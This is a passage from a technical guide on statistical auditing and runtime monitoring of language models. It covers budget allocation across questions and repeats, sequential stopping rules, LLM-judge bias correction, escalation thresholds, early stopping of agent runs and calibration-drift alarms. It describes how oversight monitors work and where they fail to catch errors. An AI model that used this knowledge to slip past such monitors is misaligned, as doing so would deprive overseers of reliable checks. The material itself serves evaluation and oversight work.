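Labelling several replies to each question saves effort but gives less information than labelling the same number of replies to different questions, because a model that knows the answer to a question will usually get it right every time. Suppose an overseer draws ten replies to each of 30 questions and finds all 300 right. If the replies were independent, the overseer could conclude that the error rate is below 1%. But if the ten replies to each question are always all right or all wrong, the overseer has only 30 independent results and can conclude only that the error rate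 is below 9.5%.

Shared mistakes can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a model gives the same wrong answer to one question ten times, each time with 95% confidence, a bet that it is right only 90% of the time doubles with each answer and turns \$1 into \$1,024. That single question would be enough to reject calibration, even though a calibrated model is bound to get some questions wrong.

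Dey and colleagues therefore treat the prompt as the unit. Their audit averages the residuals within each prompt and multiplies only residuals from different prompts. This extends the correction in *T-Cal*, which removed the product of each answer's residual with itself. They show that if a test multiplies residuals from replies to the same prompt, the bias is as large as the chance variation the test is meant to allow for, and adding prompts doesn't remove the bias.

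In a betting test, the overseer can average the multipliers for all the replies to a question and then multiply these averages across questions. An average of fair bets is still fair, however closely the replies depend on each other. Ten wrong replies to one question double the capital only once. The counts given earlier also refer to different questions: 290 labels for the fixed test, averages of 128 and 159 for Wald's test, and 299 clean answers.

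## Dividing a budget between questions, repeats and labels

Ten labelled replies to one question give the overseer less information than one labelled reply to each of ten questions. Repeating a question can still be worthwhile, because a new question can cost far more than another reply to an old one. Someone has to write the new question and work out the right answer, whereas checking another reply against an existing answer key costs almost nothing. The right number of repeats depends on these costs and on how much the model's results vary.

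### The variance of an average score

Suppose the overseer wants to know a model's average accuracy on some type of question. They draw $n$ questions of that type at random and ask the model each one $K$ times. Question $i$ has a success rate $x_i$, the share of replies that would be right in the long run.

The audit's average can miss the true average for two reasons. The success rates differ between questions, with variance $\tau^2$, so the audit may happen to include too many easy ones. The replies to each question may also be lucky or unlucky. A single reply, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has variance $x_i(1-x_i)$, and $\sigma^2$ is the average of this over all questions. Averaging $K$ replies divides $\sigma^2$ by $K$, and averaging $n$ questions divides both parts by $n$:

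$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average score}) = \frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2/K}{n}.$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula and applies it to a test whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $\tau^2$ is 1/12 and $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. Compared with one reply per question, two replies cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds, because $\tau^2/n$ remains, whereas adding questions reduces both parts of the variance.

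The overseer can estimate $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ from a pilot in which the model answers each question twice. The two replies split (one right, one wrong) with probability $2x_i(1-x_i)$, so $\sigma^2$ is half the share of split pairs. The two variances sum to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average accuracy. If accuracy is 80% and 12% of the pairs are split, $\sigma^2$ is 0.06 and $\tau^2$ is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. The examples below use these values.

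Lowering the temperature does not replace repeats. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature 0 always gives its more likely answer. This removes $\sigma^2$ but triples $\tau^2$ from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance is therefore the same as with one reply at temperature 1, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

### The best number of repeats

Let $c_q$ be the cost of a labelled question and $c_s$ the cost of each reply. The audit costs $n(c_q+Kc_s)$, so a budget $B$ pays for $n = B/(c_q+Kc_s)$ questions. Putting this into the variance gives

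$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)(c_q+Kc_s) = \frac{1}{B}\left(\tau^2c_q+\sigma^2c_s+\tau^2c_sK+\frac{\sigma^2c_q}{K}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on $K$. Their product is fixed, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2c_q}{\tau^2c_s}}.$$

*Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* (A'Hern, 2021) gives the same formula for medical studies that take several samples from each patient.

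Suppose a reply costs \$0.02. If a labelled question costs \$2, the formula gives 7.7, or about eight replies per question. If a labelled question costs \$0.10, it gives 1.7, or about two. The table shows the cost of estimating average accuracy with a standard error of 2 percentage points, or a 95% interval of about ±4 points.

| Replies per question | Questions needed | Cost at \$2 per question | Cost at \$0.10 per question |
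|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | \$808 | \$48 |
| 2 | 325 | \$663 | \$46 |
| 4 | 288 | \$599 | \$52 |
| 8 | 269 | \$581 | \$70 |
| 16 | 260 | \$603 | \$109 |

The cost changes little near the best number of replies per question, so a rough pilot is enough to choose it. When questions cost \$2 each, using four replies instead of eight raises the cost by only 3%, but using one raises it by 39%. A second reply lowers the total cost only if $c_q/c_s$ is above $2\tau^2/\sigma^2$, which here means a question has to cost at least 3.3 times as much as a reply.

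Sometimes the overseer cares only about a fixed benchmark of $N$ questions. For this case, *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) multiplies the $\tau^2$ part of the variance by $1-n/N$. This subtracts a constant, $\tau^2/N$, from the variance, so the best $K$ stays the same until the overseer has used every question. After that, only repeats help. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU. It therefore spent money on new questions first, and on new prompt wordings only when the questions had run out. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) recommends using at least three wordings of each question and spending the rest of the budget on more questions.

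Repeats help more when the overseer compares two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between questions cancels out of the difference in their scores. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) found that on MATH500 the standard error from varying replies was about twice the standard error from the choice of questions. That makes $\sigma^2$ for the difference about four times $\tau^2$. If each question costs \$2 and each pair of replies, one from each model, costs \$0.04, the best $K$ is about 14.

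### When grading each reply costs money

The formula counts the label as part of the cost of the question, which is right if one answer key works for all the replies. If a person has to read each reply, the cost of reading belongs in $c_s$. Suppose preparing a question costs \$2 and reading a reply costs \$0.50. Each reply then costs \$0.52 in all, and the best $K$ falls from 7.7 to 1.5. If the overseer instead takes questions from user logs for \$0.10 each and pays an expert \$2 to judge each reply, the formula gives a $K$ of 0.2, so the model should answer each question once.

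Canonicalization can reduce the amount of grading, because replies with the same answer need only one grade. In the arithmetic example, a person would have graded three answers instead of ten. This doesn't help with essays or long agent runs, where each reply is different and may contain its own mistakes.

### Average accuracy and individual questions

The best $K$ minimizes the error in an average, where lucky replies to one question offset unlucky replies to another. Errors on a single question don't cancel this way. Two replies to each of 325 questions are enough to estimate average accuracy to within about 4 points, but not to tell which answer the model usually gives to any one question. CITE needs nine unanimous replies for that, and hundreds if two answers are almost equally common. An overseer who has to certify each question should therefore use a stopping rule for single questions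 to choose the number of replies.

Even for an average, the data that give a precise estimate may not be enough to show that it is precise. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers estimating the average over 4,400 planned runs, five on each of 880 coding tasks, with a budget of 1,100 runs. If all five runs of each task have the same outcome, one run per task gives this average exactly. But the overseer can't tell from one run per task that the outcomes don't vary, so a valid interval has to be wide enough to allow for the possibility that they do.

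Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once and use the other 220 runs for second attempts at randomly chosen tasks. If none of the 220 pairs disagree, the simpler of their intervals extends about 1 point on either side. With 1,100 of the 4,400 runs drawn at random, the interval would extend about 2 points at an accuracy of 80%. But if 26 pairs disagree, the simpler interval extends 2.9 points, which is worse than random drawing. When they replayed recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, their main method gave narrower intervals than random drawing for 15 of 16 model configurations. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

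### Letting early results direct later queries

A fixed plan gives every question the same number of replies, even when the first few are enough. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published optstop, a program that decides during a test when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes its Bayesian model, which estimates the success rate on each question and the average for the whole task. Optstop stops repeating a question when the credible interval for its success rate is narrow enough, and ends the task when the interval for the average is narrow enough too. The default is a 97% interval, and the paper's experiments required a width of 5 points. A fallback rule ends sampling when the interval is barely shrinking.

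Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten replies per question. The tests ran to the end while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. It would have cut 57–97% of the planned trials, or 59–84% when replies were scored only as right or wrong. Stopping early would have changed the mean score by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most.

Part of this saving may come from starting with so many replies per question. With the variances used above, 200 questions give a standard error of 2.3 points with ten replies each and 2.5 points with two. A fixed plan of two replies per question would therefore also remove 80% of the trials, with little loss of precision.

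In a simulation with right-or-wrong scores, the nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. For such scores, optstop's interval also describes only the average success rate on the questions in the test, so an overseer who wants to know about new questions has to add the variation between questions. With 200 questions and $\tau^2$ at 0.10, a 97% interval for new questions would be at least 9.7 points wide, however many replies the overseer collected.

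Optstop has a safeguard for success rates near zero. A long run of failures makes the interval narrow, so the program might stop just before a rare success, and a single success may be what a test for dangerous abilities is meant to detect. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, so the interval has to be narrower than 1 point instead of 5.

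In a simpler model with independent trials and a uniform prior, 68 failures in a row narrow a 97% interval to less than 5 percentage points, but it takes 348 to narrow it to less than 1 point. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 50% chance of failing 68 times in a row and a 3% chance of failing 348 times in a row. Pilditch's main experiment, where the lowest success rate was about 5%, never triggered the safeguard, but a separate analysis tested it.

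Optstop determines when to stop, whereas Kher and colleagues choose which prompt to run next. They estimate the number of prompts on which a system's success rate exceeds a threshold such as 90%. After each reply, they update the probability $g$ that the prompt's success rate is above the threshold. Each prompt adds $g(1-g)$ to the variance of the count, so a prompt with $g = 0.5$ adds 0.25 and one with $g = 0.99$ adds about 0.01. They next query the prompt for which another reply should reduce this variance most.

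Counting the questions an agent passes reliably can be more informative than its score on a single run. On GAIA, a set of web-search questions, an agent passed 17 of 27 questions in one run. After repeated runs, the most likely number of questions it would pass more than 90% of the time was six.

Compared with sampling every prompt equally, the method needed 43–44% fewer replies on two agent benchmarks and over 50% fewer when comparing two chat models. In a separate study, where a language model gave graded scores instead of passes and fails, the method reached the same accuracy with 81–88% less budget. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it saved nothing at a threshold of 95%. The model refused nearly all the requests almost every time, and it takes many replies per request to show that a rate is above 95%. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the method saved 54–84%.

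An overseer can also use earlier models' results to choose the questions. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July, predict the new model's chance $p_i$ of answering each of $N$ questions correctly. They then pick question $I$ with probability $q_I$, score the reply as $Z$ and estimate average accuracy as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i+\frac{Z-p_I}{Nq_I}.$$

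Dividing by $q_I$ compensates for picking some questions more often than others, so the estimate is right on average even if the predictions are wrong. To get an interval that is valid no matter when sampling stops, Hsu and Shekhar bet against each possible value of the accuracy and keep the values that the bets have not ruled out.

Choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than the adaptive rules. One reason is that poor predictions slow the method down. Another is that a rarely chosen question gets a very large correction, so the bets have to be small enough not to lose everything on it. If the least likely question has 1/50 of the uniform probability, its correction is 50 times as large, and the largest permitted stake on the accuracy being above 80% falls from 0.56 to 0.02.

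*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation, likewise reports that random sampling can remain competitive when a new model is much better than the models in the historical data. Adaptive testing also takes longer, because each query or batch must wait for earlier results. Random sampling is therefore a sensible default for auditing a new frontier model, unless each run is expensive enough to justify the wait.

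### Combining automated grades with a few human labels

When people have to judge the replies, labels may use up most of the budget. A language model can grade every reply cheaply, but its grades may be biased. The overseer can measure the bias on a random sample and subtract it.

Suppose a language model judge grades 10,000 replies and approves 90% of them. People then label a random 400 of these replies. They reject 40 that the judge approved and approve none that it rejected. The judge's approval rate was therefore 10 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 80%. The correction works on average however biased the judge is, because the random sample estimates the bias across all 10,000 grades.

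A good judge also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error in this example is about 1.5 points, and the overseer would need about 690 human labels to match that using human labels alone.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human labels the overseer can save. If $n^*$ human labels would be enough without a judge, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the human labels and the best prediction of them from the judge's grades, the number needed can't fall below

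$$n^*(1-\rho^2),$$

however many replies the judge grades. With $\rho^2$ at 0.7, for example, 65 human labels and 2,000 automated grades are as informative as 200 human labels. The minimum is 60.

How far a judge reduces the number of human labels needed depends on how many wrong answers it approves, and the judges in Mouzouni's tests approved 38–94% of them. Suppose 80% of the replies are right and the judge approves all of those. If it also approves 38% of the wrong ones, $\rho^2$ is 0.57 and the minimum is 87 human labels instead of 200. If it approves 94% of them, $\rho^2$ is only 0.05 and the minimum is 190. The result is still unbiased with a bad judge, but the overseer needs almost as many human labels as without one.

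The overseer can save more by sending people the replies on which the judge's grades are least informative. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, do this one reply at a time. For each reply, they use the judges' outputs to predict the human label as $m$. They then request a human label with a probability $\pi$, which is higher when the label is harder to predict. A reply with a 50% chance of human approval gets 3.6 times the probability of one with a 98% chance, within set limits. In its simplest form, each reply contributes

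$$m+\frac{R}{\pi}(Y-m)$$

to the average, where $Y$ is the human label and $R$ is 1 if the overseer requested it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the prediction for a bad reply is 0.9, the human label would be 0 and $\pi$ is 0.2. Four times out of five, the overseer requests no label and the reply contributes 0.9. One time in five, it contributes 0.9 − 5 × 0.9 = −3.6. The average is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 3.6 = 0, which is the correct label. This works only if every reply has some chance of getting a human label. An overseer who checks only the replies on which the judge is uncertain will never find the judge's confident errors.

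Gao and colleagues use bets to turn these contributions into an interval that holds at all times, so the overseer can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, their method needed about 870 human labels to reach a width of 10 points, while the best competing method needed about 1,100.

Both figures are high for an interval of that width. With a sample size fixed in advance and no judge, about 385 human labels are enough for a 95% interval, and about 660 for a 99% interval. Part of the difference is due to letting the overseer stop at any time, which requires more labels. An overseer who can commit to a number of labels in advance may do better with a fixed random sample and the simple correction.

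### What to fix before the audit starts

An audit plan should state the precision the overseer needs, the permitted error rate, the maximum budget and the verdict if the budget runs out. It should also specify which quantity the precision refers to, because estimating accuracy to within 4 points on new questions, estimating it to within 4 points on a fixed benchmark and certifying every question require different samples.

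The error level should cover all the conclusions the overseer intends to draw. Three separate audits, each with a 5% error rate, can have an almost 15% chance of at least one error between them. The plan should also name the method for computing the interval, so that nobody can pick the most convenient one afterwards. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual normal approximation tends to give intervals that are much too narrow in small audits.

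The maximum budget has to allow for long replies. The \$581 plan includes \$43 for 2,152 replies at \$0.02 each. If every reply ran to 60,000 tokens at the price given earlier for GPT-6.1 Sol, the replies alone would cost \$1,291. Cheng and colleagues therefore reserve enough money for every run to reach its maximum length.

If the overseer chooses queries adaptively, the plan should specify the selection rule and require a complete log. For methods that choose questions or human labels at random, the log has to include the selection probabilities, because the overseer can't correct the estimate without them.

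Suppose a company will use a model only if its accuracy on new questions is above 75%. It plans to ask 269 questions and sample eight replies to each, which gives an interval of about 4 points on either side of the observed accuracy. If the observed accuracy is 80%, the model passes, because the whole interval is above 75%. If it is 78%, the result is inconclusive, because the interval runs from about 74% to 82%.

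In such cases, *Cer-Eval*, a method by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), reports that it needs more data. In tests with GPT-4o, stopping early also saved 20–40% of the questions. A company can continue past 269 questions only if it has used an interval that stays valid each time the results are checked, as *Cer-Eval* does. The company should state in its plan, before testing, what it will do with a model at 78% if it has no money for more questions. For a use where mistakes would be serious, it should not deploy the model.

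## Setting a runtime monitor to accept, sample again or escalate

Once a model has passed its audit and is in use, the overseer needs a rule for handling each answer the model gives. A runtime monitor can accept the answer, sample again, or escalate by sending the question to a person. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong.

### When to escalate

Suppose a review costs \$5 (six minutes at \$50 an hour) and a wrong answer that reaches a user costs \$200. Accepting an answer that has a probability $e$ of being wrong then costs $200e$ dollars on average, so the monitor should escalate when $200e$ is more than 5, or when $e$ is above 2.5%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold, the review cost divided by the error cost, gives the lowest expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated.

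The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss a fifth of errors, reviewing a wrong answer saves only \$160 on average, and the threshold rises to 3.1%.

The threshold applies to the calibrated chance of error, not the model's stated confidence. If a model states 98% confidence in answers that are right 94% of the time, a monitor that relies on the stated figure accepts them at an average cost of \$12 each, when a review would have cost \$5. Small calibration errors near the threshold matter much less, since accepting an answer with a 3% chance of error costs \$6 on average, only \$1 more than reviewing it. The fixed-length test used earlier would need about 2,600 labels to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one, so an overseer with few labels should first look for groups of answers whose error rate is far above the threshold.

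A monitor that applies the formula outside the model avoids the errors a model makes when it decides for itself when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano and over 100% for two other models. When an error cost four times as much as a review, so that the right threshold was 75%, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 65% of the time. This rose to 87% when the prompt stated the costs and the model reasoned for longer.

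### When another sample is worth buying

Another sample is useful only if it might change the monitor's decision. Suppose that, on labelled questions, a second reply matches the first 90% of the time when the first is right and 57% of the time when it is wrong. The monitor can then use Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the chance that the first reply is wrong. The table shows the average saving, before subtracting the cost of the sample, if the monitor takes the cheaper action after seeing the second reply.

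| Chance of error now | If the replies match | If they differ | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.4% | \$0 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 4.2% | \$0.34 |
| 3% | 1.9% | 11.7% | \$1.03 |
| 20% | 13.7% | 52% | \$0 |

When the chance of error is 0.1%, the monitor accepts the answer whatever the second reply is, and at 20% it always escalates. At 3% it would escalate without a second sample, but accepts if the second reply matches the first. If a second sample costs \$0.02, it is worth buying when the chance of error is between about 0.6% and 3.9%.

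Looking only one sample ahead can make the monitor stop too early. At a 5% chance of error, one matching reply leaves 3.2%, which is still above the threshold, but two leave 2.1%. Buying the second reply, and the third if the second matches, saves about \$0.64 per answer. To allow for this, the monitor can work backwards from the last permitted sample. If $k$ more samples are allowed, the lowest expected cost is

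$$V_k(e) = \min\{\,200e,\ 5,\ c + E[V_{k-1}(e')]\,\}, \qquad V_0(e) = \min\{200e,\ 5\},$$

where $c$ is the cost of a sample and $e'$ is the chance of error after seeing it. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats the choice between continuing and handing over to a stronger model as the same kind of problem, and describes it as a relative of Wald's test with a time limit and unequal costs.

The formula excludes money already spent. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) makes this point about systems that try a cheap model before an expensive one. Once the cheap model has answered, its cost is sunk, and the decision to continue depends only on the next step's expected gain and its price.

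The 5% example assumes that a second match is as informative as the first. But a wrong answer that has appeared twice may well be one the model always gives, so the overseer should estimate the match rates separately for two, three and more samples.

Waiting also has a cost. Suppose each second of delay costs \$0.01, a sample takes 30 seconds and a reviewer responds in ten minutes. A sample then costs \$0.32 and a review \$11. The escalation threshold rises to 5.5%, and a second sample is worth buying when the chance of error is between about 1.7% and 8.1%. In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) allow the penalty for delay to grow faster than the wait, so the tenth second can cost more than the first. They study questions with two possible answers and models whose accuracy is known. They show that when each reply carries little information, the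 best plan with a fixed number of queries costs four times as much as the best sequential one.

### What to do when the samples run out

A monitor needs a cap on the number of samples and a default action for questions still undecided at the cap. Suppose that, on some type of question, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.8 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.2. The monitor accepts an answer once that answer is three votes ahead. In the table, a needless review is one in which the leading answer was right.

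| Cap on replies | Undecided at the cap | Missed errors, default escalate | Needless reviews, default escalate | Missed errors, default accept the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 0.8% | 38% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2% | 18% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 5% | 1.5% | 4% | 2.5% |

If the monitor accepts the leading answer by default, a higher cap reduces missed errors because fewer questions end in a near tie. If it escalates by default, a higher cap leads to far fewer needless reviews but slightly more missed errors, because a few wrong answers that would have gone to a person now reach a lead of three. At the costs used here, escalating is the better default at all three caps, since the leading answer is wrong 20% of the time when sampling ends undecided.

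The monitor can stop before the cap when the remaining replies cannot change the outcome. With a cap of five and a tie after four replies, no answer can still get three votes ahead, so the monitor can escalate at once. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) calls this deterministic curtailment and extends it to answers that have not appeared yet.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, build refusal into the stopping rule. Their method estimates the margin as replies come in and then does one of three things. It stops early, spends the rest of the budget on a majority vote, or refuses because the budget looks too small. With $N$ replies left, at most $K$ possible answers and a margin that is at least $d$, it considers the vote reliable enough if

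$$(K-1)\,e^{-Nd^2/2} \le p^*,$$

where $p^*$ is the permitted error rate. With two possible answers, 16 replies left and $p^*$ at 5%, the margin has to be at least 0.61.

The version with a guarantee gives an answer other than the mode with probability at most $p^*+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate of its margin estimate. Liu and colleagues also bound needless refusals, but that bound includes an error term that has to be measured for each application. The guaranteed version needs more replies than their budget of 16 allowed, so they tested a version without a guarantee on Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, that version used 22.3% fewer samples than eight per question and refused 18.8% of the questions. With 10,000 questions a day at the prices above, it would save \$357 a day in samples and add \$9,400 in reviews. The reviews pay for themselves only if more than 2.5% of the refused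 answers would have been wrong.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method refused half of the difficult questions, and 82.5% of the answers it gave were right. The 17.5% error rate is seven times the escalation threshold, so the monitor would still have to send most of these answers to a person unless another score could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

### From one answer to 10,000 a day

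A limit on the chance of error for each answer doesn't limit the number of errors in a day. If the monitor accepted 10,000 answers, each with a 2.5% chance of error, 250 would be wrong on average. Real answers vary in risk, as in this example:

| Calibrated chance of error | Answers a day | Expected errors | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7,000 | 14 | Accept |
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 | Accept |
| 4% | 600 | 24 | Escalate |
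| 15% | 400 | 60 | Escalate |

Each day, the monitor accepts 9,000 answers and misses 34 errors. Reviewers find errors in 84 of the 1,000 answers they check, at a cost of \$5,000. Although only 0.38% of accepted answers are wrong, a day without any missed errors is practically impossible.

The most direct way to control the total number of missed errors is to add up the calibrated chances of error for the accepted answers and keep the sum within a daily limit. To reduce the expected number of missed errors from 34 to 20, the monitor would have to escalate another 1,400 answers from the 1% group. This would cost \$7,000 to prevent 14 errors, or \$500 per error. If an error costs \$200, the limit isn't worth it. If the company keeps the limit anyway, it is treating an error as costing at least \$500, and should say so when it sets the threshold.

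When reviewers are scarce, the monitor should send them the riskiest answers first. With only 500 reviews a day, they would check all the answers in the 15% group and 100 in the 4% group, and the expected number of missed errors would rise to 54.

The accuracy of such sums depends on calibration. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used them to estimate the errors left in unreviewed patient records. Its calibrated score had an ECE of 0.058, compared with 0.278 for the language model's reported confidence. With an average calibration error of about 28 percentage points, a sum is useless for enforcing a daily limit of a fraction of a percent.

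Some companies may want to be 95% sure that a whole day passes without a missed error. If the monitor accepts 10,000 answers a day, their chances of error have to add up to about 0.05, which is an average of 0.0005% per answer. By the rule of thumb from the audit, showing an error rate that low takes about 600,000 labelled answers without a mistake.

The same difference arises when the monitor runs a statistical test on each question. A 5% limit on false certification allows up to 500 false certifications among 10,000 unstable answers. The overseer can limit the chance of even one false certification to 5% by dividing the 5% among the questions. The betting test for a probability above one half then has to reach \$200,000 instead of \$20 on each question, which takes 22 unanimous replies instead of seven.

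A less strict goal is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false certifications among all certifications. *SCORE* (2026) requires this rate to stay at or below α at every moment in an endless stream, using thresholds that change as the stream goes on. In a simple version, the overseer assigns question $t$ a share $\gamma_t$ of the error budget, with all the shares adding up to 1, and certifies the answer if its capital reaches

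$$\frac{1}{\alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R+1)},$$

where $R$ is the number of answers certified so far. With equal shares for 10,000 questions, the first question needs \$200,000, but after 999 certifications the next one needs only \$200, and after 4,999 it needs \$40. This works because the certifications already made dilute a new false one. By the definition of an e-process, question $t$ then adds at most $\alpha\gamma_t$ to the expected share, and these amounts add up to α.

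With 8,000 certifications, a 5% false discovery rate still allows about 400 false ones.

### Stopping an agent before it finishes

An agent may take dozens of steps before it answers, and the monitor can save money by stopping a run that is going wrong. Many systems use a verifier, a model that reads the work so far after each step and scores the run's chance of success. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) turns these scores into a sequential test. It tests the hypothesis that the run will succeed, so a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

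Even with a calibrated verifier, a monitor can stop many runs that would have succeeded. Suppose the verifier gives 99,000 runs a 0.005 chance of success and another 1,000 runs a 0.5 chance. Because it is calibrated, 495 runs in the first group would succeed and 500 in the second. A monitor that stops every run with a score of 0.01 or less would stop 495 of those 995 runs, even though each run it stops has only a 0.005 chance of success. Checking the score after every step creates more chances for false alarms.

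E-valuator uses the density ratio, which compares how likely the scores so far are in failed runs and in successful ones:

$$M_t = \frac{p(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{failure})}{p(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{success})}.$$

If the monitor knew these probabilities exactly, $M_t$ would be an e-process, and stopping when it reached $1/\alpha$ would limit false alarms to α. No other e-process grows faster on average in failed runs, measured by its logarithm. In practice the overseer has to estimate the ratio from labelled runs. For each step, a simple classifier learns to predict the chance of success $g_t$ from the scores so far. By Bayes' rule, if a share $\pi$ of all runs succeed,

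$$M_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

If 57% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current one a 20% chance, the ratio is 4 × 1.33, or about 5.3.

Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from labelled runs instead of using $1/\alpha$, because the estimated ratio may be wrong. They set aside half of the labelled runs and record the highest ratio that each successful run in that half reached at any step. They then choose one of the largest of these values as the threshold, so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a share $\alpha$ of future successful runs will ever exceed it. This holds even if the classifier is poor, as long as future runs resemble the labelled ones.

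With too few successful runs, even the highest recorded value isn't a safe threshold, so the method never raises an alarm. It needs at least $\log\delta/\log(1-\alpha)$ successful runs. For a total false-alarm rate of 5%, split as in the paper into 4.5% for α and 0.5% for δ, that is 116. If 57% of runs succeed and half the runs go to training the classifier, the overseer needs about 400 labelled runs in total.

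The tests covered six datasets and three agents, including Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | Failed runs caught | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's raw score | 84% | 60% |
| Density ratio with an adjusted $1/\alpha$ threshold | 84% | 41% |
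| Raw score with a threshold from successful runs | 36% | 12% |

On MATH, stopping runs early with E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. That is a modest saving for the accuracy lost, and a false-alarm rate of 31% would be too high for most uses. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70, and E-valuator can't extract information that their scores don't contain.

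E-valuator limits the rate of false alarms but not the rate of missed errors. An overseer who cares more about missed errors can swap the two hypotheses, so that the test limits the share of failed runs that pass. The overseer still needs the cost rule with either limit, because a false-alarm rate doesn't give the chance that a given run will fail. The false-alarm limit also applies to each run separately, so false alarms add up across runs. If 9,500 of 10,000 daily runs would succeed, a 5% limit allows 475 false alarms a day, or \$2,375 in reviews.

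The method works with any series of scores. An overseer who can't see an agent's steps could treat each repeated answer as a step and use the agreement or stated confidence so far as the score.

### Noticing that confidence no longer matches accuracy

All these rules depend on labels collected before deployment, so the overseer has to keep labelling to find out whether the rules still hold. Escalated answers get labels anyway, but they include only answers the monitor did not accept. Errors reported by users are also a biased sample. The overseer therefore needs to check randomly chosen accepted answers too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends continuing to sample ordinary, flagged and borderline cases, and recording the threshold and grader version used for each. Without that record, the overseer can't tell a change in the model from a change in the grading.

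Suppose people check 50 of the 9,000 accepted answers each day, at a cost of \$250. The average accuracy implied by the monitor's confidence scores is 99.6%, and the overseer wants to detect a drop to 98%. The audit's bet on calibration multiplies the capital by 0.98/0.996 for each right answer and by 5 for each wrong one. If accuracy is already 98% when the test begins, the capital grows from \$1 to \$20 after about 184 labels, or four days.

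The alarm is slower if accuracy falls late, because the bet slowly loses money while the claim is true. If accuracy falls on day 100, so little capital is left that the alarm takes another 62 days. The overseer can shorten this delay by starting a new bet every day with 1/365 of a dollar and adding up the capital of all the bets. To raise the alarm by itself, the bet that starts on the day of the change has to grow 7,300-fold, which takes about 545 labels, or 11 days. The chance of a false alarm over the year is still at most 5%.

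Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, spreads the money over an unlimited number of starting times by giving the bet that starts at time $\tau$ a share of $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$. These shares add up to 1. The total capital is easy to update, because

$$M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1} + w_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the latest multiplier and $w_t$ is the share of the bet that starts at time $t$. With daily starts, a bet that begins on day 100 needs about 15 days instead of 11, but the monitor never has to end.

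Farran's own test, PITMonitor, detects any change in how outcomes compare with forecasts, so a model that has always been overconfident by the same amount sets off no alarm, but an improvement may. In simulations with numerical forecasts and a 5% limit on false alarms, it raised one in 3.8% of runs. It needed an average of 77 labelled outcomes to detect a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that started in a small part of the data and spread. At 50 labels a day, collecting 1,919 outcomes would take 38 days. ADWIN, a popular detector, needed only 27, 27 and 115 outcomes and raised fewer false alarms, but it gives no guarantee for a stream of unlimited length. PITMonitor also detects changes more slowly after a long stable period, because it bases its bets on all earlier data.

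*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) recommends two changes to such tests. The first is to make the test one-sided, so that it rejects only overconfidence, as the bet on spot checks does. An overcautious model causes needless reviews but not missed errors. The second is to add a tolerance, because with enough labels any test will eventually find differences too small to matter. For instance, the overseer could bet against an accuracy of at least 99.4% instead of 99.6%.

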